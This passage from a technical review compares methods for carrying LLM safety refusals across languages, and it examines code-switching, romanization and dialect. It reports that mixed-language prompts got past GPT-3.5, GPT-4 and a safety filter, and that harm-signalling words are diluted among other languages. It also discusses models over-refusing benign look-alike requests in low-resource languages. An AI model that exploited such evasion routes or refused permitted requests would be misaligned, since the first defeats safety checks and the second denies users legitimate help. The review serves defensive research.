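RG^t is the gap in the target language t, computed by the model in training. RG^d is the gap for the same pair in the dominant language d, computed by a frozen copy of the model, so it is a fixed target. β is a scaling factor, set to 1 or 1.5. The second term protects the dominant language. It grows as h^d, the trained model's representation of the English prompt at its last token, drifts from the frozen copy's representation.

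Suppose the gap for the snooping request is 1.58 in English and 0.05 in Swahili. With β at 1, the first term is (0.05 − 1.58)², or 2.34. Training lowers this term by making the Swahili refusal more likely or the Swahili instructions less likely, until the gaps match. With β at 1.5, the term reaches zero when the Swahili gap is 1.05, so a larger β sets a lower target. DPO has no such target, because its loss keeps falling as the margin grows.

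If the Swahili gap exceeds the target, the squared term pulls it back down. Zhao and colleagues write in an appendix that the model would keep or even widen its gap in this case, but a squared loss does not behave that way. This matters when English is the weaker language. If the model prefers to help with some harmful request in English but refuses it in Swahili, MPO will train it to help in Swahili too.

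The training data used 100 harmful English prompts from a public dataset, pairing the model's own refusal of each with a harmful answer from the dataset. Translating these pairs into six more languages with Google Translate brought the total to 700. On MultiJail, MPO cut Llama-3.1-8B's average failure rate from 31.9% to 6.0%. DPO on the same pairs reached 14.7%, and the best of the other methods tested reached 11.5%. The gap between DPO and MPO was largest in Swahili, where DPO left the rate almost unchanged at 37% and MPO cut it to 11%. In Gemma 2 9B, which was safer to begin with, MPO cut the average from 11.0% to 6.8%.

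The method depends heavily on some of its details. Without the division by length, the trained model failed on 45.1% of prompts, more than before training. When the second term was replaced with a standard penalty on changes in the model's word probabilities, the model failed on 42.1%. Dropping that term altogether made the model slightly safer, with a failure rate of 4.9%, but its average score for multilingual conversation fell from 5.25 to 4.86 out of 10.

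The choice of source language matters just as much. With Arabic as the standard instead of English, failures fell only to 17.0%. With Bengali they rose to 58.2%, and the English failure rate went from 14.6% to 35.6%, so a weak source language can damage the strong ones. Chinese was the better source for Qwen2.5, which was trained heavily on both Chinese and English. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the individual English gaps with their average, 1.58, as the target for every pair, safety improved only a little. Much larger fixed targets ruined the model's general ability.

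### A teacher that sees the English version

Qin and colleagues do without example answers in any language. Their teacher and student are the same model, and only their prompts differ.

1. The student gets a harmful request in, say, Bengali, and nothing else.
2. The teacher, a frozen copy, gets the Bengali request, its English version, and an instruction to reason in English and then answer in Bengali.
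3. One of the two writes an answer. In the on-policy version it is the student, and in the off-policy version it is the teacher.
4. At each token of that answer, both models calculate probabilities for the next token, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

The instruction to answer in Bengali keeps the student from learning to reply in English. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\tilde w_t\,D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_S(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\Vert\,p_T(\cdot\mid x,x_{\text{en}},C,y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

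Here x is the request in the target language, x_en is its English version and C is the instruction. The answer y has n tokens, p_S and p_T are the student's and teacher's probabilities for the next token, and D_KL is the reverse KL divergence between them.

The weight w̃_t lets some tokens count more than others. In a refusal, a few words such as "I can't" settle the matter and much of the rest is filler. The weight before scaling is

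$$w_t=\Big(1-\frac{H_t}{\log K}\Big)\big(1-p_S(y_t^*)\big)$$

H_t is the entropy over the teacher's K = 32 most likely next tokens, so the first factor is close to 1 when the teacher gives one token nearly all the probability. y_t* is the teacher's most likely token, and the second factor is large when the student gives that token a low probability. Suppose that at the start of a refusal the first factor is 0.9 and the student gives y_t* a probability of 0.2. The weight is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Later, the first factor is 0.3 and the student gives y_t* a probability of 0.7, so the weight is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. The weights are then scaled to average 1. In an answer of just these two tokens, they would become 1.78 and 0.22.

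The formula gives more weight to tokens where a confident teacher disagrees with the student, and it has no term for safety. In a check on 1,000 training prompts, GPT-4o marked the tokens that carried the safety decision, and their average weight was about 1.6 times that of the other tokens. Still, the weighting contributes much less than the teacher. On-policy training of LLaMA-3-8B cut the average MultiJail failure rate from 21.21% to 3.33% without weights and to 2.03% with them.

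The training prompts were in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali, but failure rates also fell in other languages. LLaMA-3-8B's failure rate in Swahili fell from 69.5% to 4.1%. Qwen-3-8B's average failure rate fell less, from 21.7% to 10.0%, largely because it still wrote garbled Swahili.

The teacher's input is critical. The table gives Qin and colleagues' results for LLaMA-3-8B with on-policy training. MMMLU tests general knowledge and MGSM tests school mathematics, both in many languages.

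| Extra help for the teacher | MultiJail failures | MMMLU | MGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 21.21% | 48.17 | 56.04 |
| A ready-made refusal | 11.55% | 18.58 | 30.65 |
| English version only | 6.98% | 30.31 | 16.00 |
| Instruction to reason in English only | 8.00% | 34.56 | 38.62 |
| English version and instruction | 2.03% | 48.16 | 58.11 |

Giving the teacher a ready-made refusal cut LLaMA-3-8B's MMMLU score from 48.17 to 18.58. Guessing on the four-option questions would score about 25, so the model had probably stopped answering in the expected form. Qin and colleagues suggest that a teacher shown the refusal passes on a shortcut instead of the judgement behind the refusal. This can't fully explain the results, because giving the teacher only the English version also lowered LLaMA-3-8B's score by 18 points, while Qwen-3-8B's score rose slightly with ready-made refusals. A developer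 should therefore test general ability after every change to the teacher's prompt, even one that seems harmless.

The teacher also has to stay frozen. Other work on self-distillation slowly updates the teacher towards the student. When Qin and colleagues moved the teacher 5% of the way towards the student at each update, Qwen-3-8B ended up failing on 35.5% of prompts, far more than before training.

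### Pulling the representations together

Bu and colleagues train on English answers only, with an ordinary method such as DPO, and add a penalty that uses translated prompts without answers. If the model represents the snooping request in nearly the same way in every language, then what it learns to do with the English version should carry over to the others.

For each translation of a prompt, they take the vector at the last token in a chosen layer, pass it through a small linear map that they train along with the model, and scale the result to length 1. These unit vectors, one per language, become the columns of a matrix. The singular values of the matrix, σ₁, σ₂ and so on in falling order, show how much of the columns lies along each of a set of perpendicular directions. If all the vectors lie on one line, σ₁ is the only one above zero. The squares of the singular values always add up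 to the number of languages, m, so σ₁ can grow only if the others shrink. The penalty rewards a dominant σ₁:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cons}}=-\log\frac{e^{\sigma_1/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{m}e^{\sigma_j/\tau}},\qquad \mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{cons}}$$

The temperature τ sets how sharply the penalty responds to differences between the singular values, and λ sets how much it counts. With two languages whose vectors have cosine c (1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular), the singular values are √(1+|c|) and √(1−|c|). At a temperature of 1 this gives:

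| English and Swahili vectors | Cosine | σ₁ | σ₂ | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perpendicular | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.693 |
| Similar | 0.8 | 1.342 | 0.447 | 0.343 |
| Identical | 1 | 1.414 | 0 | 0.218 |
| Opposite | −1 | 1.414 | 0 | 0.218 |

Opposite vectors get the same penalty as identical ones, because both pairs lie on a single line. This is probably harmless, because translations tend to start with some similarity and the penalty then pushes them closer. But if a language's vector started by pointing away from the English one, training would push it further away.

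A lower temperature reduces the penalty for small differences. At 0.2, the value Bu and colleagues recommend, the penalty for a cosine of 0.8 is only 0.011, so removing the remaining differences would barely lower it. That fits their finding that higher temperatures made the model safer but weakened its general ability in other languages.

A more serious gap in the penalty is that it pulls translations of one request together but does nothing to keep different requests apart. The penalty would be at its minimum if the model used the same vector, in every language, for both the snooping request and a request to recover one's own messages. Only the DPO term works against this, and all its pairs rank a safe answer above an unsafe one.

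The table shows the results for Qwen-2.5-7B on 180 test prompts in ten languages.

| Training | Average safety rate | Swahili safety rate | Variance × 100 | Pairwise agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.55% | 6.11% | 13.14 | 0.50 |
| DPO in English | 66.44% | 7.22% | 12.44 | 0.54 |
| DPO with the penalty | 95.94% | 92.78% | 0.07 | 0.97 |

The drop in variance means the standard deviation between languages fell from 36 points to under 3. Another table in the paper lists the final variance as 0.70, but the ten scores give 0.07, so 0.70 is apparently an error. On MultiJail, the rate of unsafe answers in five languages missing from the training data fell from 8.1% to 0.5%.

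The jump in Swahili may come partly from the model switching to English rather than from better judgement. Bu and colleagues report that the trained model often answers prompts in low-resource languages in English. The untrained model writes poor Swahili, and a judge that scores safety from 0 to 10 may well give garbled text a low score. That would explain why the untrained model's safety rate was only 6% here, although it gave unsafe answers to just 31% of MultiJail's Swahili prompts. A clear refusal in English would raise the score without making the model any better at answering in Swahili.

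The choice of layer involves a similar trade-off. Applying the penalty to the last layer gave the highest safety and agreement, but the model's score on MMMLU-lite, a shorter version of the multilingual knowledge test, fell from 55.2 to 52.7. Applying it to the middle-to-late layers improved the knowledge score but increased safety less. English knowledge hardly changed with the choice of layer. The multilingual score likely fell because making the vectors alike in the last layers removes information the model needs to write in a particular language. A developer who wants replies in Swahili should therefore try the middle-to-late layers first and measure the language of the replies as well as their safety.

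Harsher versions of the penalty improve safety further but lose more knowledge. Directly rewarding similarity between every pair of languages raised the safety rate to 98.1% but cut the knowledge score to 45.9. Removing the linear map had almost the same effect. The standard penalty worked much better on Gemma 2 9B, whose knowledge score rose from 49.3 to 54.6.

### Changing only part of the network

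All three methods can change any weight in the model. Miao, Qiu and colleagues (*Who Bridges Safety?*, 2026) instead look for the parts that produce refusals and train only those. For each language, they rank the neurons in each layer by how much each contributes to refusing 802 harmful prompts, and discard those that matter just as much for 1,000 ordinary prompts. They then link two neurons in neighbouring layers if they are active together unusually often on harmful prompts, or if changing the earlier one changes the later one. They call the links that English shares with another language "shared safety pathways".

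Disabling the shared pathways in Qwen3-8B raised its rate of unsafe answers to non-English MultiJail prompts from 43.9% to 79.0%, while disabling the same number of random links left the rate at 44.1%. Miao and colleagues also trained the pathways in Gemma 2 9B, updating under 1% of the parameters, and the average rate of unsafe answers across five languages fell from 12.3% to 2.3%.

This is good evidence that the pathways matter for refusing, and it supports the view that some failures are missed triggers. It is weaker evidence that the pathways can recognise harm. The ordinary prompts did not resemble the harmful ones, so the chosen neurons may respond to anything that sounds alarming. It is also hard to explain why disabling all of a language's pathways in Qwen3-8B did slightly less damage (77.4%) than disabling only the shared part.

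Sparse weight editing, which Liang, Wang and Wang proposed in February 2026, changes a small set of weights directly, without training. Qin and colleagues warn that training-free methods may not carry over from one set of prompts to another and can reduce general ability. They didn't test weight editing, but another training-free method, which adds a refusal direction to the activations, left LLaMA-3-8B about as unsafe as before in their tests.

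### Data, cost and typical failures

| | MPO | Self-distillation | Singular-value penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed in each target language | Prompts, refusals and harmful answers | Prompts | Prompts |
| Needed in English | The same | Prompts, and good behaviour already in place | Prompts with good and bad answers |
| Main cost | Writing and translating answers | Generating answers during training | A moderate amount of extra training text |
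| Failures seen so far | A weak source language makes the others worse | Garbled replies where the model writes badly; loss of general ability with the wrong teacher prompt | Replies in English; loss of knowledge in other languages |

Bu and colleagues put the training text at about 0.6 million tokens for English DPO, 1.8 million with their penalty and 15 million for MPO. Qin and colleagues estimate that producing pairs of answers with GPT-4o for MPO and similar methods cost $1,200, compared with nothing for self-distillation. That price depends on their workflow, and the original MPO recipe is much cheaper because the model writes its own refusals and the harmful answers come from an existing dataset. Self-distillation takes longer to train than DPO because the model has to write answers throughout training. For LLaMA-3-8B, one pass through the data took 2.1 hours on one GPU, compared with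 1.35 hours for DPO. After 30 minutes, though, the failure rate on MultiJail was 2.7% with self-distillation and 11.1% with DPO.

Translation quality affects the methods differently. MPO outperformed the methods it was compared with when using translations from three systems of different quality. With the singular-value penalty, a weaker translator left safety intact but lowered the multilingual knowledge score from 52.7 to 47.8. For self-distillation, Qin and colleagues warn that a bad translation gives the teacher and the student different questions, though they don't measure the effect.

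Self-distillation looks like the best starting point for a model that already refuses well in English and writes the target language competently. If the model's English behaviour also needs improving, the singular-value penalty has an advantage, because its English pairs can correct that behaviour at the same time. None of these methods will teach a model to write a language it barely knows.

### Baselines run by rival teams

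The rankings above deserve caution because the figures for competing methods usually come from the people who proposed the new one. MPO is an example of how much this can matter. Zhao and colleagues found that it cut Llama-3.1-8B's failures on MultiJail by about four-fifths. When Qin and colleagues used it on the slightly older LLaMA-3-8B, failures fell by less than half, from 21.2% to 11.8%, and English failures rose from 2.5% to 5.4%. Qin and colleagues trained the model on refusals written by GPT-4o, while the original method uses the model's own refusals.

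Bu and colleagues used a third source of answers and found that MPO lowered Qwen-2.5-7B's English safety rate from 93.3% to 81.1%. They acknowledge that differences in data may have made their baselines weaker than the published versions. In Swahili, the MPO-trained model answered safely on only 4.4% of prompts in one of their tests, but its rate of unsafe answers in the other was 0.3%. Both results can be true if the model wrote mostly nonsense and only the first test penalized nonsense.

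Miao and colleagues report scores for MPO and several older methods that match the original MPO paper to the last digit, so they presumably copied the scores from it. Copying avoids a careless rerun, but the two papers cite different scoring procedures, so the new method's score may not be on the same scale as the copied ones. Qin and colleagues cite the singular-value penalty but didn't run it, so their results don't show whether self-distillation beats it. A fair comparison would need a neutral team to tune all the methods equally and score them with one judge.

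### Whether the models refuse too much

Over-refusal would not show up in the general-knowledge scores, because questions about history or physics rarely sound harmful. Finding it takes benign twins.

Bu and colleagues tested safety and general knowledge but not over-refusal. In their main experiments, Zhao and colleagues checked for side effects on knowledge, mathematics and conversation, which would also miss over-refusal. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that their teacher might refuse too much and mention tests on benign requests, but they report no results from them.

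Bu and colleagues damaged 30% of their training translations by cutting them short or inserting unrelated text, and the trained model's safety rate stayed at about 96%. They take this to mean that safety doesn't depend on precise translation. It could also mean that the model had learned to refuse in the translated languages largely regardless of the request. They themselves note that the model seems to block prompts in low-resource languages when it is uncertain what they say.

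The other two methods also changed the models more than simple copying would. After self-distillation, LLaMA-3-8B was more cautious than its teacher, failing on 2.0% of MultiJail prompts compared with the teacher's 3.75%. With MPO, Llama-3.1-8B's English failures fell from 14.6% to 2.2%, although English was the source language and the second term of the loss was meant to keep its representations unchanged. Both changes are welcome if all the extra refusals were of harmful requests, which can't be determined without the benign half of the test.

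The risk of refusing harmless prompts is probably highest in low-resource languages. Balani and Panda found that small models' representations separate harmful prompts from harmless look-alikes much less clearly in Swahili than in English. If training makes such a model refuse more in Swahili without improving that separation, it will refuse more of the look-alikes too.

All three methods could include harmless requests in their training data. For MPO, the developer would add pairs in which the useful answer is preferred, and the English gap would set how strongly the model should favor that answer. Self-distillation needs only the prompts, provided the teacher helps when given the English version. The singular-value penalty needs English pairs in which the useful answer is preferred, and perhaps a further term that keeps the vectors for harmless and harmful requests apart.

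### Moral and political answers

These methods work for refusals, but that doesn't establish that they can carry a moral stance from one language to another. Refusals are already present in the model and are much the same for thousands of requests, whereas answers about ageing parents should match in how much weight they give each consideration. Bu and colleagues include value stances in their definition of consistency, but their experiments cover only safety. Zhao and colleagues leave the values of different cultures to future work. They justify using English as the standard by arguing that safety rules are universal, which is reasonable for requests about bomb-making but much less so for questions about family duty.

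In the closest direct test, by Weeber, Ceron and Padó, political opinions trained in English spread to four other Western European languages. The study used plain DPO, not a method designed for transfer, and included no low-resource language.

Each method would also have its own difficulty with the question about parents. In self-distillation, the teacher reasons in English, and Li, Kang and De Bie found that the language of reasoning can shift moral verdicts. Any leaning in the English reasoning would carry over to the Hindi answers, so someone would have to check the English answers first.

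MPO suits values in that it transfers the strength of a preference, so a mild preference in English can remain mild in Hindi. But averaging over tokens makes it insensitive to small but important differences. Suppose two 300-token answers differ only in a ten-token instruction for the user to take their mother in. Even if the model assigns each of those ten tokens 20 times the probability in one answer as in the other, the reward gap is only about 0.1.

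The singular-value penalty could remove clues the model needs. Facts the user states, such as a family custom, appear in every translation and should survive. But the language itself is sometimes the only clue to where the user lives, as in the Spanish message about an emergency. Pushing all the vectors together makes that clue harder to use.

A direct test would be fairly easy to build from existing parts. A developer could train a chosen stance on a few hundred value questions in English, apply each method to translated prompts, and have native speakers of Hindi and Swahili label which considerations the answers raise and which way they lean. The test should include neighbouring questions that training didn't cover, such as what parents owe their adult children, to see whether the stance spreads further than intended. It should also include questions where the right answer depends on the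 country, because a method that made those answers uniform would have carried over too much.

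## Messages that mix languages

The methods for carrying refusals from English to Hindi all assume that a message is in one language, but many bilingual people mix languages within a message or sentence. Safety research often studies this mixing, called code-switching, as an attack on models, but *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a literature review, points out that in Africa it is a normal way to communicate. A model that declines the snooping request in Hindi and in English may still answer "yaar, partner ke messages chupke se kaise padhun?", so developers have to test mixed messages separately.

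### Kinds of mixing

People switch languages between sentences or within one. Within a sentence, one language, which linguists call the matrix language, usually supplies the grammar, and the other supplies only some of the words. In the snooping request, the matrix language is Hindi, and English supplies only "partner" and "messages". Writing Hindi in Latin letters (romanization) differs from mixing languages, because a romanized message may contain no English. The table shows the differences, mostly with the harmless request to recover one's own messages.

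| Kind | Example |
|---|---|
| Switch between sentences | "I deleted some messages by mistake. Unhe wapas kaise laun?" |
| Switch within a sentence | "yaar, apne deleted messages recover kaise karun?" |
| Romanized Hindi, no switch | "mitaye hue sandesh wapas kaise laun?" |
| Instruction and text in different languages | A Hindi request to make an English email more polite |

People who mix Hindi, Bengali, Marathi or Urdu with English often write everything in the Latin alphabet because it is easier to type, while people who mix Chinese, Japanese or Korean with English usually keep the original script (Winata, Anugraha and colleagues, 2026, *Can Large Language Models Understand, Reason About, and Generate Code-Switched Text?*). A test in Devanagari, the usual script for Hindi, would therefore miss much of what Hindi speakers type.

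### Writing natural examples

Natural examples of mixed-language text can be hard to find. *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (2026) uses artificial Hindi-English questions and answers because real ones could not be obtained. It replaces about 40% of the content words in Hindi text with English ones from a dictionary. It leaves the small grammatical words in Hindi, because bilingual people don't normally swap those.

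Random replacement ignores such limits. Two common measures of mixing don't detect the problem:

$$\text{CMI}=\frac{N-\max_\ell t_\ell+P}{N},\qquad \text{SPF}=\frac{P}{N-1}$$

N is the number of words, t_ℓ is the number in language ℓ, and P is the number of places where the language changes. The code-mixing index (CMI) measures how much mixing there is, and the switch-point fraction (SPF) measures how often the language changes. The snooping request has eight words, six of them Hindi, and four switches, so its CMI is 0.75 and its SPF is 0.57. "Yaar, saathi of sandesh chupke from kaise padhun?" has the same scores, but nobody would write it. A model's failure on that sentence is weak evidence of how it would treat real users.

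Winata and colleagues compared several ways of having a language model, GPT-5.2, mix languages. They rewrote difficult factual questions in 16 variants, including romanized ones, and asked native speakers to rate a sample for naturalness from 1 to 5. Eleven models then answered the questions, averaging 16.9 on the English originals.

| Instruction to GPT-5.2 | Naturalness | Models' average score |
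|---|---|---|
| Swap words at random | 3.53 | 14.5 |
| Mix naturally | 3.68 | 14.6 |
| Mix naturally, keep English grammar | 2.99 | 14.9 |
| Mix naturally, keep the other language's grammar | 3.88 | 14.4 |

Random swapping probably did better here than it would have with a dictionary, because a capable language model is likely to avoid the worst combinations even when it picks words freely. The questions with English grammar sounded least natural but were slightly easier for the models. A developer who relied on them would be testing the model on sentences people rarely write and could slightly overestimate it.

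As in other tests, the best test messages come from native speakers writing from a brief, in the script they normally use. A language model can draft more if it keeps the grammar of the users' main language and native speakers check the results. *Indi-RomCoM* (2026), a test set of romanized Indian languages mixed with English, acknowledges that controlled generation may miss phonetic spellings and language mixing within a single word, so developers should add both by hand.

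### Harmful requests

The review of low-resource languages cites an experiment in which mixed prompts got past GPT-3.5's safeguards 67% of the time and GPT-4's 40% of the time. Both models are long out of date. *BanglaShield* (Kabir, Tariquzzaman and colleagues, 2026) tested six newer models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemma 4 31B, on the same prompts in Bangla script, in romanized Bangla, and in Bangla mixed with English, Hindi or Urdu. The models first classified each prompt by severity and then, separately, replied to the unsafe ones. A reply counted as appropriate if it refused a harmful request or responded usefully to a merely offensive message.

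| Form | Unsafe prompts classified as safe | Appropriate replies |
|---|---|---|
| Bangla script | 47.0% | 78.3% |
| Mixed | 49.1% | 77.0% |
| Romanized | 63.4% | 68.0% |

Mixing languages made little difference on average, but changing the script made replies clearly worse, partly because models misunderstood the messages. Command A+, for example, rarely helped with romanized harmful requests, but its share of appropriate replies to offensive messages fell from 71% to 25%.

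The small effect of mixing may not carry over to real messages. Kabir and colleagues replaced about 40% of the words with aligned translations, and they acknowledge that this doesn't follow the grammar of natural code-switching. Their mixed prompts kept the remaining Bangla words in Bangla script, and their romanized prompts added no English, so neither matches the snooping request, which is both mixed and romanized.

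*Going PLACES* (2026) includes mixed-language prompts written by participants in the Global South who were trying to get unsafe pictures from image generators. The researchers ran a safety filter, ShieldGemma, on each mixed prompt and on a version with the non-English parts translated into English. The filter rated more than 90% of the prompts safe in both forms, but it rated 2.13% of all prompts unsafe in English and safe when mixed. Mixing languages therefore hid at least a fifth of the prompts the filter would have caught in English.

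One explanation is that words that signal harm influence the model less when other languages surround them. *Attributional Safety Failures in Large Language Models under Code-Mixed Perturbations* (2025) found this effect by measuring how much each word affected the output. In the snooping request, the phrase that signals harm would be "chupke se".

### Confused replies

A model can also fail to understand a mixed-language request. Cohere Labs' *Mix, Fine-Tune, Break*, a report from a volunteer team, tested Tiny Aya Global, a small multilingual model, on harmful prompts that mixed English with Hindi or Romanian. Native and near-native speakers checked the prompts. The team's judge model labelled a reply "confused" if it was in the wrong language, treated the prompt as a translation exercise, or was incoherent for reasons unrelated to safety.

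About 30% of the original model's replies were confused, and this share rose to 44–45% after fine-tuning in English on harmful data. The original model refused only 66% of the prompts, but a test with only two labels would have rated it 96% safe by counting confused replies as safe. Excluding those replies, about 6% were harmful (4 out of 70).

The team doesn't report how many prompts it used, so the size of the error is unknown. It also doesn't report how often the same requests confused the model in plain Hindi, Romanian or English. The 30% could therefore reflect weak language skills in general as much as mixing, and the team's suggestion that it comes from the model's multilingual architecture goes beyond the evidence. The case for a separate label is still strong, because confused replies may become either refusals or harmful answers when a model understands mixed text better.

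### Facts and the language that anchors them

Mixing English into a factual question asked in another language can help a model answer correctly. Mazumder, Pathak and colleagues (2026) built a test set, IndicKLAR, and asked open models the same questions in English, in 11 Indian languages, and in mixtures of each with English. Accuracy in the Indian languages was up to 0.50 below English (on a scale from 0 to 1), but in the mixtures it was within about 0.05 of English on average. Romanizing the questions without adding English helped much less, so the English words mattered more than the script.

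This seems to contradict Winata and colleagues, who found that mixing lowers scores. But they compared mixed questions with English ones, whereas the large gain in Mazumder's study is relative to the Indian languages. Park, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs*, made both comparisons at once, using questions from Winata's set. They also measured which language a model's representation of a mixed question is closer to, which they call its anchor:

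$$\text{AB}=\tilde s(\text{mixed},\text{English})-\tilde s(\text{mixed},\text{other})$$

Here s̃ is the similarity between two representations, rescaled so that unrelated questions score about 0 and identical ones 1. If a mixed Korean-English question has a similarity of 0.8 to its English version and 0.6 to its Korean version, its anchor bias AB is +0.2, where a positive value means closer to English. The table gives averages for ten models, with anchor bias taken over the upper half of the layers.

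| Question | Anchor bias | Answer score (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| English | – | 14.8 |
| Mixed, English grammar | +0.25 | 11.3 |
| Mixed, other language's grammar | −0.32 | 8.7 |
| Other language | – | 6.7 |

The representations of mixed questions fall between those of the two languages, which fits both earlier results. The language that supplies the grammar seems to pull the representation towards it. Questions with English grammar also had more English words (59%, against 40%), but in the two models the researchers checked, the effect persisted among questions with similar proportions of English words. But when they kept the words and changed only the order, the language of the words decided which side the representation fell on, and the grammar only changed how far.

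In Park's results, mixed questions that used the other language's grammar closed only about a quarter of the gap to English, far less than in Mazumder's. Mazumder's questions followed fixed templates, and every prompt began with three examples from the English set, which may have helped with the mixed questions more than with the purely Indian-language ones. The mixed questions also had important words in English, often including the name being asked about. A model that learned a fact about the "Northern Territory" from English text can recognise that name more easily than its Bengali translation.

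In the snooping request, by contrast, the English words "partner" and "messages" are harmless, and the phrase that makes the request objectionable, "chupke se", is in Hindi. A developer could test whether this matters by replacing only that phrase with "secretly". If refusals rise, the model is either failing to understand the Hindi phrase or giving it too little weight, which a general measure of language mixing would not show.

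Park and colleagues also tried to correct the anchor without training. In the last 30% of the layers, they moved the vectors for non-English words part of the way towards the average vector for the English words in the same question. This raised average scores by 0.1 to 1.7 points in all 13 models they tested. The method might also restore some missed refusals, but their experiments covered only tasks such as question answering and topic classification. It could not help with a message whose English words are all irrelevant.

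There is very little evidence on values other than refusals. *Safety Alignment Illusion* (Bhatnagar, 2026) measured how strongly six open models, including the small and old GPT-2 and TinyLlama, favored stereotypes over their opposites. Average bias was lowest in Hindi-English, at 1.30, compared with 1.40 in English, but the paper's significance tests reportedly show less bias in English. These results conflict, so the study doesn't establish whether mixing languages makes stereotyping worse.

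### Choosing the language of the reply

Even a model that judges a mixed message correctly may reply in the wrong language. *OLA* (Oh, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) examined 335 real conversations that mixed Korean and English and found that users stated which language they wanted in only about 13% of them. In the rest, the model had to infer it.

Native speakers decided which language a user would expect. For a question with words from both languages, they chose the matrix language, which is the one that supplies the sentence's grammar. When the instruction and the text to be worked on were in different languages, their choice depended on the task. Someone who asks in Korean for a summary of an English article wants the summary in Korean, but someone who asks in Korean for edits to an English email wants the email to stay in English.

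Five models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, chose the correct reply language for 61–86% of the questions with mixed words and 58–68% of the tasks with a separate text. They were almost always right when the prompt named the language, so they could write it but had failed to infer it. In most errors, they used the non-English language when they should have used English. Gemini 3 Pro replied in English to only 22% of English questions that contained some Korean words. Models that refuse Hindi or Swahili requests in English have the opposite problem, and training against English replies could make models even more likely to answer English questions in another language.

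The models seemed to rely on superficial cues, such as the share of letters in each script and the language of the last word. Telling the models the rule raised Gemini 3 Pro to 97% but lowered Qwen 2.5 from 75% to 26%. Having the models choose a language before answering didn't reliably help either.

Preference training helped somewhat. Oh and colleagues trained OLMo 3.1 with DPO on 1,079 mixed prompts, each with a preferred reply in the matrix language and a rejected reply in the other language. The model's rate of replying in English to English questions with Korean words rose by about 8 or 9 points (the paper's table and text differ slightly). The rate rose more for English questions with Chinese words, although the training data had no Chinese. But when the instruction was in English and the text in Korean, the score fell from 48% to 44%. A data set should therefore include tasks where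 the matrix language alone doesn't determine which language to reply in.

### Training on mixed data

Training data that mixes languages can also make a model's knowledge more consistent. In *From Unverifiable Domain Text to Cross-Lingual RLVR via Code-Switched Task Synthesis*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) turned English texts about medicine and cybersecurity into multiple-choice questions by hiding a phrase and asking the model to pick it from the options. A program can check the answer, so the result can serve as a reward in reinforcement learning. They then made mixed-language versions. Some had the passage in one language and the options in the other, and others had phrases from both languages inside the passage.

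The table shows results on matched English and Korean cybersecurity questions, in percent.

| Training | Both right | Only English right | Only Korean right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.1 | 28.2 | 13.0 |
| English | 28.1 | 30.0 | 7.3 |
| English and Korean, separately | 29.2 | 29.8 | 7.1 |
| Mixed versions added | 34.8 | 27.1 | 6.7 |

Much of the rise from 15.1% to 34.8% comes from the model learning more about cybersecurity. The gap between English and Korean accuracy grew from 15 points to 20. A better sign of transfer is how many of the questions the model answered correctly in English it also answered correctly in Korean. That share rose from 35% to 56%, compared with 49% after training on the two languages separately. In a comparison on one model, mixing languages inside the passage helped more than putting the answer options in another language.

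This experiment measured knowledge, not values, and used models of only about 3 billion parameters. Each test question was entirely in English or Korean. The experiment therefore shows that mixed training data can connect two languages, but not that the model will handle a mixed message properly.

Few published studies train a chat model's values on messages that mix languages. *Code Mixologist* (2026), a guide to building models for mixed-language text, calls for safety training to include harmful prompts that mix languages. The closest precedent is *Safe at the Margins* (2025), which applies preference training for safety to Singlish, a variety of English spoken in Singapore, using real Singlish text instead of translations. *Beyond Monolingual Assumptions* (2025) surveys instruction tuning on mixed-language text, but mostly to improve performance on language tasks. *Direct Preference Optimization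 for English-Mandarin Code-Switching Speech Recognition in Audio LLMs* (2026) uses preference pairs for a different purpose, to stop models from translating mixed-language speech when they should transcribe it.

Safety filters have received more direct training. Kabir and colleagues trained a small classifier on all three forms of Bangla, and it let through at most 1% of unsafe prompts in any of them. But 576 of the 698 safe prompts in its test were customer-support requests the researchers had made from product reviews. A complaint about a parcel is easy to tell from a harmful request, so the result doesn't show that the filter could distinguish the snooping request from its harmless counterpart.

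A reasonable experiment for a chat model would adapt Qin and colleagues' self-distillation by telling the teacher to reply in the matrix language and the user's script. The training set would need natural versions of both the snooping request and the request to recover one's own messages, with the switches in different places, so that the model doesn't learn to refuse all mixed-language requests. The test should include some switching patterns and language pairs left out of training. It should also include the question about ageing parents, since a model could learn to refuse the snooping request reliably in mixed Hindi-English and still give different advice in the mix than in either language alone.

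## Dialect, slang and formality

Even within one language, a request's register can change how a model answers it. Someone who wants to recover their own messages could write "Could you explain how to restore messages I have deleted?" or "yo how do i get my deleted texts back", and a model should help both times. But style affects whether models refuse, and this has at least three causes that need different fixes.

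A model may misunderstand a request written in dialect or slang. *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (2025), for example, reports systematic differences in how models reason about African American English and other varieties. Or the model may understand the request but talk down to the user because they write in dialect, explaining the steps as if to a child. It may also misjudge intent from style, treating a harmless request as suspicious because it contains slang or a harmful one as respectable because it sounds professional. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) found that message length did not explain why models often refused to rewrite Spanish hate speech in harmless words. It suggests that informal language or idioms may be the reason, but this is still a guess.

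A developer can tell the faults apart by asking the model to restate the request in plain language, asking it to describe the writer, and comparing its refusals across styles.

### The matched-guise test

Linguists study attitudes to dialect with matched guises. Stanford HAI's *Covert Racism in AI* describes the classic version, in which a French-English bilingual reads the same text in both languages and listeners describe the speaker. Because the speaker and text are the same, any difference in the descriptions comes from the language.

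Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, adapted this design to language models. They took 2,019 tweets in African American English, such as one that begins "I be so happy when I wake up", and paired each with a translation into standard American English. They put each version into a sentence like "a person who says … tends to be" and recorded the probability that the model gave to adjectives such as "lazy" as the next word. The prompts never mentioned race. The score for an adjective x is the average log ratio over the n pairs:

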